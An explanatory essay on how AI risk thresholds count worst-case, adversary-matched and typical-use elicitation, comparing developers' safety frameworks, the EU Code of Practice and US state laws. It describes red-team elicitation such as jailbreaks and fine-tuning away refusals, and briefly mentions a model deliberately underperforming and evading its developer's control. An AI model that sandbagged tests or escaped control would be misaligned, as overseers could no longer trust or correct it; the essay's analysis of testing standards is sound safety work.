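# Worst-case elicitation versus typical-use estimates in AI risk thresholds

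## What does it mean for a model to have a dangerous capability?

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could help someone cause severe harm. The usual examples are helping to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon and helping to break into computer systems. The companies that build the most capable models test for such abilities before release, and many of them have published what they will do if they find one. But the test results depend on who is using the model and how hard that person tries, because a trained team may get most of the way to a harmful goal with a model that is no help to a curious beginner.

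*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to advance an adversary along a path to misuse. It distinguishes this potential from realised harm, which also depends on the user's intent, where the model runs and any filter on its output. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno reserves the word "dangerous" for skills that materially weaken a constraint on some credible route to harm, however impressive a skill may otherwise be. For example, a model can explain uranium enrichment very well and change little, because the reader still lacks centrifuges and fissile material. To work out which constraints matter, developers write a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model could help.

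### Thresholds and safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Safeguards are measures that stop or limit misuse of an ability, such as training the model to refuse, screening requests and answers with classifiers, monitoring, or limiting access. Developers set out their thresholds and the matching safeguards in frontier safety frameworks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as typically sets of if-then commitments. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a general pattern in which a company may restrict a model to verified users if it crosses a lower threshold, and may not release it to the public at all if it crosses a high one. Restriction to verified users is a form of trusted access, which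 gives vetted users abilities that the developer blocks for the public.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares compute, risk and capability thresholds as triggers for companies' safeguards. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used in training. It is easy to check, but it includes large harmless models and misses small dangerous ones. A risk threshold caps the probability and size of a harm, much as aviation regulators cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but frontier AI lacks the failure data that aviation has. Capability thresholds, the most common type in published frameworks, are a compromise, because capability is easier to measure than risk and more closely related to it than computing power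 is. But capability is still only an indirect sign of risk, which also depends heavily on the user.

Developers set thresholds in advance partly because strong safeguards take time to build. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) adds another reason. If a team has not agreed on the threshold at the design stage, its experts will end up debating it while they read the results.

### Why one model gives many results

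Musheno compares a harmful outcome to a gate, and an actor's expertise, money, equipment and contacts to rungs on a ladder leading up to it. If a model adds a few more rungs, that might be enough for a well-equipped laboratory to reach the gate but far too few for a beginner.

How well a model performs also depends on the skill of the person using it. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. The simplest method is prompting, and a request that breaks a task into steps often gets a better answer than a bare question. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Extra computation lets the model reason for longer, or produce many answers from which the user picks the best. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can improve a particular skill or remove refusals. Testers inside a company may also have a helpful-only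 model, a version trained not to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. When testers miss such gains, their score understates what the model can do, a problem called under-elicitation.

According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a measured rate of harmful output depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, and changing any of them changes the rate even when the model stays the same. The paper also gives a formula for how much evidence a failed attempt provides. Let *q₁* be the chance that a procedure gets the harmful result from a model that has the capability, and *q₀* the chance that it does so from a model that lacks it. A failure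 then provides |log₂((1 − *q₁*)/(1 − *q₀*))| bits of evidence. Suppose *q₀* is 1%. If a skilled team with a *q₁* of 90% fails to get the harmful result, the odds that the model has the capability fall to about a tenth of what they were. If the team's *q₁* is only 10%, the odds fall by about 9%, so the failure provides very little evidence.

### Three reference points

Anyone who sets a threshold therefore has to decide whose results count, and there are broadly three answers.

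In worst-case elicitation, testers use every means they have, including fine-tuning, to approach the maximum capability that anyone could extract from a model. They can get close but can hardly prove that they have reached the maximum, since someone may publish a better technique next month. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* observes that a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community.

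Adversary-matched elicitation tests a model with the skill, money and access that a specific, plausible attacker would have. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* takes this approach, treating enough effort as roughly what the relevant adversaries would realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. Redwood Research describes using a red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, which must be at least as capable as the real adversary. In its example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors represents lone-wolf terrorists, and probably outnumbers all of them put together.

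A typical-use estimate measures what ordinary users, or ordinary members of a named group, achieve with the model. It usually comes from giving a sample of people a task and counting how many finish. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) warns against carrying findings over from benign tasks. It says research on malicious use has to look at the worst case for determined bad actors, while research on ordinary collaboration looks at average improvements for typical users.

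Labels in the literature can be misleading. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "maximal capability evaluations" for adversary-matched tests, which simulate attackers of varying sophistication. Some of these attackers have only easily available tools and common jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals).

Whether a model crosses a danger threshold can depend on who uses it and how, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a laboratory task stands in for a hard step in making a weapon, and the developer sets its threshold at a 50% success rate. With the model's help, 5% of people working alone in an ordinary chat window finish the task. Trained teams finish it 40% of the time, and trained teams that also fine-tune the model finish it 70% of the time.

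The same model scores 70% under worst-case elicitation, which is above the threshold, and 5% under a typical-use estimate of chat users, which is far below it. The adversary-matched estimate depends on the threat model. If the plausible attacker is a trained team that can reach the model only through the company's own service and cannot retrain it, the estimate is 40% and the model stays below the threshold. If the same team can download the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and retrain it, the estimate is 70% and the developer must provide stronger safeguards.

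### The actor, the effort and the share

A phrase like "could enable a novice to make a biological weapon" leaves three questions open, and people often answer one and assume they have answered the others.

A threshold for dangerous capability has to specify the actor, such as a novice, an expert team or a state. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines a threshold by who may take part in the study, which threats are in scope, and how large and reliable the model's contribution must be. Even "novice" needs a precise definition. In biology, the framework defines a novice as someone who has completed at least one college-level course in microbiology or a related life science but has not finished a degree in the field.

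Then there is the effort that testers must make. Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects an attacker's time and money; the first score counts a task as solved if any of five attempts works, the second if any of a hundred does. The gap can be enormous. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, pass@5 is about 10% and pass@100 about 87%. (The larger figure also assumes that the attacker can tell which of the hundred attempts worked, which a novice may not be able to do.)

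A threshold must also specify what share of the named actors must succeed. Gupta and colleagues include such a criterion, that the model's help should lead to success across users "with a given frequency", but whoever applies it has to choose the frequency. In the invented example, if a developer lowered its line from 50% to 5%, the model would be over the threshold from every reference point. A smaller share can also mean more successes, since 5% of a thousand lone users is fifty people, while 70% of ten expert teams is seven teams.

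The most common confusion is between who a threshold concerns and how much effort testers should put into eliciting the capability. Testing novices with only the ordinary chat interface can underestimate what they could do, because a novice can copy a jailbreak that an expert wrote or download an expert's scaffold. The Frontier Model Forum points out that refusals in the ordinary release version mask abilities that even attackers with few resources could reach through jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning, and that techniques nobody has at launch may be common a few months later. A sound test of a novice threshold may therefore need experts to remove the refusals and build the best scaffold they can before novices try the task and testers count how many succeed. Experts may also have to score the results. Gupta and colleagues had specialists score attack plans written by novices, without telling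 the specialists which plans came from people with access to the model.

If a framework is vague about the actor, outsiders cannot check whether the elicitation effort was appropriate. Zhang makes this criticism of developers' policies in general, arguing that what counts as realistic depends on the actor, so a policy that doesn't specify one makes realism only an aspiration. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly credits one framework for linking elicitation to threat actors' resources but criticizes it for not stating what those resources are.

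### Why testers measure ability without safeguards

Testers usually measure a model's ability with its safeguards switched off or weakened, even though the public will never use it in that state. One reason is that a low score from a model with its refusals intact is ambiguous. The model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and decline to use it, and a clever prompt can overcome only a refusal. The other reason is that if safeguards counted towards the score, a developer could add them, see the model fall below the threshold, and conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary.

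The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) uses two thresholds. An "enabling capability" threshold concerns what a model could make possible if the developer deployed it without additional safeguards. If a model crosses that threshold, an "acceptable training or deployment" threshold concerns whether the developer can go ahead once the safeguards are in place.

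Removing safeguards does not by itself make a test worst-case. Testers who give beginners a helpful-only model are estimating what beginners could do if the refusals failed. That estimate will probably be higher than what beginners get from the public product and lower than what a specialist team could get.

### Uplift and its baseline

Success rates alone can mislead, because some people would have succeeded without the model. Uplift is how much the model increases a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift experiment have at least three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The model-only condition shows whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's output.

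They propose to express uplift as a ratio, the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it, and give 5 as an example of the smallest ratio that might matter for safety. Gupta and colleagues instead use the difference between the two and require, among other conditions, a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scoring scale. Adding invented baselines to the earlier example shows how much these measures can differ.

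| Users (all figures invented) | Success without the model | Success with the model | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone chat users | 1% | 5% | 4 | 5.0 |
| Trained teams | 32% | 40% | 8 | 1.25 |
| Trained teams that fine-tune the model | 32% | 70% | 38 | 2.2 |

A ratio of 5 picks out only the lone users, while a gain of ten points picks out only the teams that fine-tune. Both measures are valid, so a developer that promises to act on "uplift" has not yet specified which group's results would trigger action. Where unaided success is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning in itself because the model has given someone a capability they lacked.

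The baseline also needs a date. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers compare their models with different baselines. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), some use the public tools of the day, and others use the resources available in a fixed year. With a moving baseline, each new model may look like a small step beyond what is already public, even as the absolute level of ability climbs. A fixed year prevents that drift but becomes less realistic as everyone's ordinary tools improve. Whichever baseline they choose, the developers in the Forum's survey say that uplift must be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and use their own judgement to decide how much uplift that is.

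## Whose use do developers' safety frameworks count?

Developers' frameworks usually name the actor that a capability threshold concerns, such as a novice or a team of experts. Some also set a testing standard for how hard the developer's staff must try before concluding that the model cannot help that actor. Few address how many such actors the model must help.

### Anthropic's testing rule

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company then promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This promise relied heavily on tests to show when a model was nearing that level, and the first version set two numerical rules for them. Staff were to use 1% of compute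 for elicitation, and the tests were to leave a sixfold buffer, so that they would give warning while a model was still about a sixfold scale-up away from the dangerous level.

Neither number depends on who the attacker is. If a training run cost $100 million, a 1% elicitation budget would be $1 million, far more than a lone attacker could spend and far less than a government could. Such a rule is attractive because an auditor can check it.

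Anthropic dropped both numbers in version 2.0, in October 2024. Its staff would instead match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and informally estimate how much further training and research might improve the results. The company said that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation could not support a precise buffer. It had also struggled to follow the old rules. In the entry for that month in its log of policy updates (2026), Anthropic admits that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. Tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

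Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states the new rule most fully. To keep a model under its existing safeguards, the company had to show that researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from it even with "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". The researchers had to assume that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, and therefore test it without safety training. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they had to do basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

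This is adversary-matched elicitation with a margin added. The model had to be unlikely to reach a threshold even after foreseeable improvements in "widely accessible" techniques, which Anthropic defined as those a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. The margin allowed for the possibility that someone would steal the model, or modify it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service, in the months after the test. If Anthropic could not show that the model was safely below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

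The person assumed in the test could therefore be much more capable than the person described in the threshold. Version 2.2's lower weapons threshold concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, but they might be using a model that a moderately resourced group had fine-tuned for them. The test was less suited to the upper threshold, which concerned state programmes. A state can build custom infrastructure, so a margin based on widely accessible techniques may be too small.

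Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets no elicitation standard. The company still listed that version as current when it updated its policy page (2026) on December 2. The "realistic attackers" rule and the minimum of basic fine-tuning are gone, and only the changelog mentions the old numbers or the rule that replaced them. Anthropic says it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months with its evaluations, results and reasoning.

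An outsider can therefore learn how Anthropic tested a model from what it publishes afterwards, but can no longer cite a rule that the test should have met. Staff may well test as hard as before, but they could test less hard without breaking the policy.

Version 3.4 is more specific about attackers in its recommendations on safeguards. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that any frontier developer make a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using its products or by stealing its model weights. For the upper threshold, it recommends safeguards good enough that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic does not commit to following these industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It expects to meet the first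 continuously but does not guarantee it.

### Who counts in Anthropic's lower threshold

The lower threshold has changed less. Under version 2.2, a model crossed it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it. An appendix compared what such people could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. They had funding and up to a year, but started with no specialised expertise. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on version 2.0, quotes the same comparison from that version.

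A novice with a year and a budget is fairly determined and very different from an ordinary chatbot user. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice and said it was included to clarify what the threshold meant. In another footnote, Anthropic said it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold and that it kept a confidential list of the weapons capabilities that would lead it to act.

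Version 3.4 of the policy describes the actor less precisely than the policy did in 2025. It still refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, but it leaves out the year, the funding and the 2023 comparison. It covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

Anthropic never stated what share of these people a model must help, but in version 2.2 it required stronger safeguards at this level because the capability "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to do such damage. It applied the same reasoning to security. It was concerned about a large number of users having access to an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request) was more likely than theft to lead to that. It therefore did not require its security to stop some of the most skilled thieves, including state programmes that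 target the company specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that a model at this level would not add much to what those groups could already do.

That is a coherent position for a threshold about novices. If the danger comes from many people gaining an ability that few had before, the few who already have it matter less. But the position holds only if the thief doesn't share the stolen model. A group that needs no help from the model could publish the weights, giving everyone else a model without safeguards.

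### From state programmes to scarce experts

Anthropic has changed the actor in its upper threshold with each major revision. It added the threshold in version 2.1, in March 2025, for models that could substantially improve the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. An appendix to the policy defined this as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer required the actor to be a state. Version 3.3, in May 2026, changed both the actor and what a model must do for that actor to meet the threshold.

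| Version | Actor | What the model must do | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025), kept in 2.2 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantially improve their ability to develop weapons, for example through new designs or by speeding up existing processes | None given |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significantly help them make or obtain weapons and deploy them | Far beyond COVID-19 |
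| 3.3 (May 2026), kept in 3.4 | A well-resourced team | Replace the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to novel weapons | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

In footnotes to the newest wording, Anthropic describes the team as, for example, a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading international programmes. With the model, such a team could do everything from designing the agent to dispersing it, when it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number (for example, "hundreds") of world-leading specialists. Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, and is interested in the sorts of teams that attackers could realistically assemble.

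Anthropic said it revised the wording to "better track the threat model of concern". In the system card published with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It believed that its earlier arguments that particular models had not crossed the old threshold would apply equally well to the new one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, disagreed. In *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) he called the new wording "a strictly harder threshold to pass" and a further weakening of the policy. Significant help of any kind could count before, but now only replacing a top specialist does. He argues that a lack of such specialists is one of many barriers whose protective effects add up. He presumes that a well-funded state operation would have some chance of success with second-tier virologists. He also doubts that the team must be able to do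 the whole job before the model becomes dangerous.

His central point is right. Suppose a team already has its specialist and would need four years to develop a weapon, and a model cuts that to one. Version 2.2 explicitly counted a substantial acceleration of existing work, and version 3.0 would probably have counted this as significant help. Version 3.3 does not count it, because the model has not replaced anyone. In effect, the threshold no longer covers teams that already have the expertise, although a model might help them most.

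"Strictly" is too strong, though, because Anthropic narrowed the kind of help that counts but widened the range of harm. Version 3.0 required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while version 3.3 requires only comparable damage. A model that let a team without a specialist design a new pathogen about as destructive as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but might not have crossed the old one.

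By August, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), described the scarce-expert route as a reasonable main scenario but worried that Anthropic would consider no other. He also said he no longer took such documents literally. He expects a company to find a way around its threshold if a model crosses it but is harmless, and to act if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below it. If he is right, the exact wording matters less for what a company does than for whether anyone can hold it to its commitments.

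### OpenAI's two steps

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, has two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

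OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with what they could get from the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic uses the tools available in 2023, which already included GPT-4. Under OpenAI's earlier baseline, everything chatbots have added since 2021 counts as uplift, so the same model should look more dangerous than it does under Anthropic's.

OpenAI's testing standard is closer to Anthropic's old rule than to Anthropic's present policy. Staff try to approximate everything the adversary in the threat model could extract from the model. They test a version that rarely refuses, using its most capable settings and the best scaffolds available at the time. OpenAI describes this as the "high end of expected elicitation" by people trying to misuse the model. The effort depends on the access attackers will have. If the company intends to release the weights, staff should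 also fine-tune the model, as anyone who downloaded it could.

OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because scaffolds and prompting methods keep improving. This is partly worst-case elicitation, since the company tests for the strongest attacker it considers plausible and accepts that later attackers may get more from the model. Unlike Anthropic, which once used a sixfold buffer, OpenAI does not put a number on its allowance for later gains, so its staff have to decide how far the model's true ability might exceed the measured score.

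The framework assesses ability and risk in two separate steps. Staff first measure what the model can do without its safeguards and compare the result with the thresholds. If the model reaches High, the company then assesses whether its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and may deploy the model only if they do. At the Critical level, the company also needs safeguards during development.

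Invented numbers show how differently the two steps can turn out. Suppose that 1% of novices can complete a dangerous task without help and 30% can with an unguarded model. The model plainly crosses a threshold about novices. Now suppose that the released version has safeguards that only one novice in fifty can get past. Of a thousand novices who try, twenty reach the unguarded ability, and about six more of them succeed than would have without the model. Without safeguards it would have been 290 more. (If the people who can get past the safeguards are also the better scientists, as seems likely, the true figure would be somewhat higher than six.)

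The ordinary user's experience therefore doesn't affect whether a model crosses the threshold, but it can matter at the second step, when the company judges what people will be able to do with the product it releases. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had the same design. After a model crossed a threshold, red-teamers had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from it. Anthropic did not specify how many hours the red-teamers should spend or what would count as a pass.

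### How many novices?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments closely, objected that OpenAI's text does not say whether a model must help 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. The percentage matters because novices vary widely. Some have a basic technical background and a lot of patience and practical talent, while others would give up within a week. Almost any capable model will help at least one of the more able novices, but perhaps no model will help everyone who gives up easily.

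If 10,000 people with a basic background made a serious attempt, the model would enable one of them at 0.01% and all of them at 100%. OpenAI could apply either reading without contradicting its own text. The testing standard concerns only the testers' effort, so it doesn't determine which reading is right. Two companies could run the same study, find that 3% of novices succeed, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model meets the same threshold.

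A company does not need to know the right percentage to publish the one it uses. A defender of the wording could say that nobody knows enough to choose a percentage, and that false precision would be worse. This argument has some merit, since Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer for much the same reason. But without a published percentage, the decision still rests on some view of how many successes are too many, and outsiders cannot see that view.

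The objection applies equally to Anthropic's lower threshold, which requires that the model "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. It is weaker against thresholds about expert teams. There are few such teams, and one success could be a catastrophe, so a natural reading is that those thresholds are met if any realistic team could succeed.

### Other developers

In 2025, five other developers published frameworks that take different approaches to whose use counts: Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Companies revise these texts often, so the table gives the date of each version. For most of the companies, the table covers chemical and biological weapons or CBRN weapons in general.

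| Developer and version | Actor | Testing standard | Share of actors who must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds; a well-resourced team for novel weapons | None in the policy | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | Novices; experts at the upper level | High end of what attackers would extract, with refusals removed | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, 3 (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Scaffolds and other additions that people are likely to build around the model | Not stated, but the threshold refers to expected harm |
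| Meta, 1.1 (2025) | Low- and moderate-skill actors for some known weapons; high-skill actors for more destructive ones | Tools and scaffolds that the particular attacker might use | Not stated |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Someone seeking to develop and use a weapon | Full capability, including fine-tuning, scaled to the resources of the actors in the threat model | Not stated |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | The outer bounds of the model's ability | Not stated, but the person must succeed reliably |
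| xAI (August 2025) | None in the release rule | How often the model answers restricted requests | Not stated |

Microsoft's testing standard is the closest of these to Anthropic's old one. Its staff fine-tune the model, optimise prompts and connect whatever tools help most, then extrapolate from the resources they used to those the relevant attackers would have. Meta likewise prepares the model with the tools a particular attacker might use. Amazon's wording is nearer to worst-case elicitation, since its stated aim is to find the outer bounds of what the model can do, although the person in its threshold is a non-expert. The threshold also requires that this person be able to produce and deploy a weapon "reliably", which describes how dependable the model's help must be but not how many non-experts must benefit from it.

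xAI went about it differently. Its release rule for biological and chemical misuse was that the model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests. This measures the behaviour of a model with its safeguards in place, so it merges the two steps that OpenAI keeps apart, and a pass does not show whether the model lacks the knowledge or usually refuses to share it. A limit of one in twenty is also generous to anyone who keeps trying. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, fourteen attempts would give a better than even chance. In practice refusals of similar requests tend to go together, which makes repeated attempts less productive, but a skilled attacker would also choose the wording better than a random one.

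Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to an answer on the share of actors. It is based on whether the help a model gives to actors with low to medium resources results in additional expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how many people would try, how much the model raises each one's chance of success, and how much damage a success would do. A model adds one expected success if it raises the chances of a thousand people by a tenth of a percentage point each, or the chances of ten expert teams by ten points each. This approach lets a company put novices and experts on the same scale without fixing a percentage of novices in advance. However, the company has to estimate how many people would make the attempt, which no test of the model can measure.

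## Whose use do laws and official codes count?

Developers wrote the thresholds in their frameworks and can rewrite them. A law could limit that freedom by specifying both the attacker and the effort that testers must make, but none of the main laws and codes on frontier AI does both. The European Union sets a demanding testing standard but lets developers choose the attackers. California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic harm in some detail but leave the thresholds and tests to developers. The most specific official description of attackers is in a voluntary American guideline.

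### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025, restates the Act's definition. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain (the firms that build on a model and sell the results). High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

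This definition compares a model with other models and does not depend on who uses it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years.

The Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way of complying with the Act. Other companies must show compliance by other means. Signatories must always assess four risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and large-scale cyberattacks. Both of these risks cover models that greatly lower the barriers to entry for attackers or could make their attacks much more damaging. The first criterion fits the novice thresholds in company frameworks, while the second also covers people who could already carry out an attack. Under the Code, a model's reach can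 make a risk systemic, but so can "asymmetric impact", where a small number of actors can cause disproportionate harm.

Appendix 3.2 sets the standard for elicitation. Signatories must use techniques that are at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. The techniques must minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. The appendix gives extra computation, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering as examples. Signatories must also, at a minimum, match two things:

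- the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario
- the context in which the developer expects people to use the model, for example by giving it equivalent scaffolds or tools.

Because these are minimums, a developer must meet them even when its scenario involves a weak attacker. If the attacker is a student who can write only simple prompts, the developer's staff must still test with state-of-the-art techniques. This comes close to worst-case elicitation, although the glossary limits the aim to capabilities that "can likely be attained".

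Matching the expected context of use concerns the software and tools around the model. A developer could do it without testing how ordinary customers use the model, so it also differs from making a typical-use estimate.

### When the attacker and the product differ

The two minimums can give very different results. In an invented example, a company plans to sell an agent that designs experiments and operates laboratory software, and the attackers in its scenario are a small group with no programmers. The model completes 15% of the test tasks with a scaffold the group could build, but 45% inside the company's own product. A test matched only to the attackers' engineering skills would not account for the much better scaffold they can buy.

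The difference can also be in the opposite direction. If the company sells the model only as a customer-service chatbot without tools, the model might complete 5% of the tasks, while attackers who can fine-tune it and connect it to their own tools might get it to complete 40%.

The Code requires signatories to test in both ways but does not specify which result to compare with a threshold. Its other requirements lean towards the higher one. Signatories must leave a safety margin that allows for possible under-elicitation, and must interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Their reports must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, so a company can't leave out the higher figure.

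The developer makes most of the important choices first. It writes the risk scenarios, which must be "appropriate" in number and detail. It also defines the risk tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable and justifies that decision.

The Code never describes the skill or budget of someone trying to make a weapon, though it does describe outside thieves who might try to steal a model. Its security rules treat these thieves as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure already in place. The drafters could evidently have described a weapons team in similar detail, which would have settled much of what Appendix 3.2 leaves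 to the developer's scenarios.

Officials can still review the developer's choices. The Commission's AI Office receives the developer's framework and a report on each model, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise, though the public may see only a summary. The report must explain how staff elicited the model and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to a model that already counts as safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

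According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can therefore ask a developer why its scenarios leave out expert teams and get access to a newer model to check. It needs skilled staff to do this well, and the chairs of the drafting group supported a call to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

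### Three American states

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

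- provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An earlier version of the bill set the human toll at more than 100 deaths, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly.

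"Expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help, not who receives it. The state's expert report on frontier AI had warned of growing evidence of weapons risks "for novices", but the legislature did not limit the law to novices. The law could therefore cover a model that gives a beginner the advice an expert would give, or one that gives a team of experts advice they could not have worked out themselves. But the law doesn't define the phrase. A model as good as a competent biologist would help a student a great deal but add little to a team of five biologists.

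The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This sets a baseline, much as companies do when they compare their models with the tools of 2021 or 2023. A developer can excuse its model's answer by showing that a textbook gives the same information, but not by showing that a rival chatbot does. The exclusion may matter most for novices, who often need published material explained and put in the right order. If a tailored explanation counts as substantially similar to the textbook, the definition leaves out much of the help a novice would get, but less of what an expert team would want, such as a new design or a solution to a problem that nobody has written about.

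A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses its thresholds, applies mitigations, and uses outside assessors. It must comply with that framework and publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. The law contains no elicitation standard and does not require the developer to consider any particular attacker. The committee likewise said that the earlier version "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans.

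In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law does not require developers to mitigate the risks they find. This is largely right. A company has to provide only the safeguards it promises in its framework, and it may promise few. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

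New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The laws differ mainly in how outsiders can check a developer's work.

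| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
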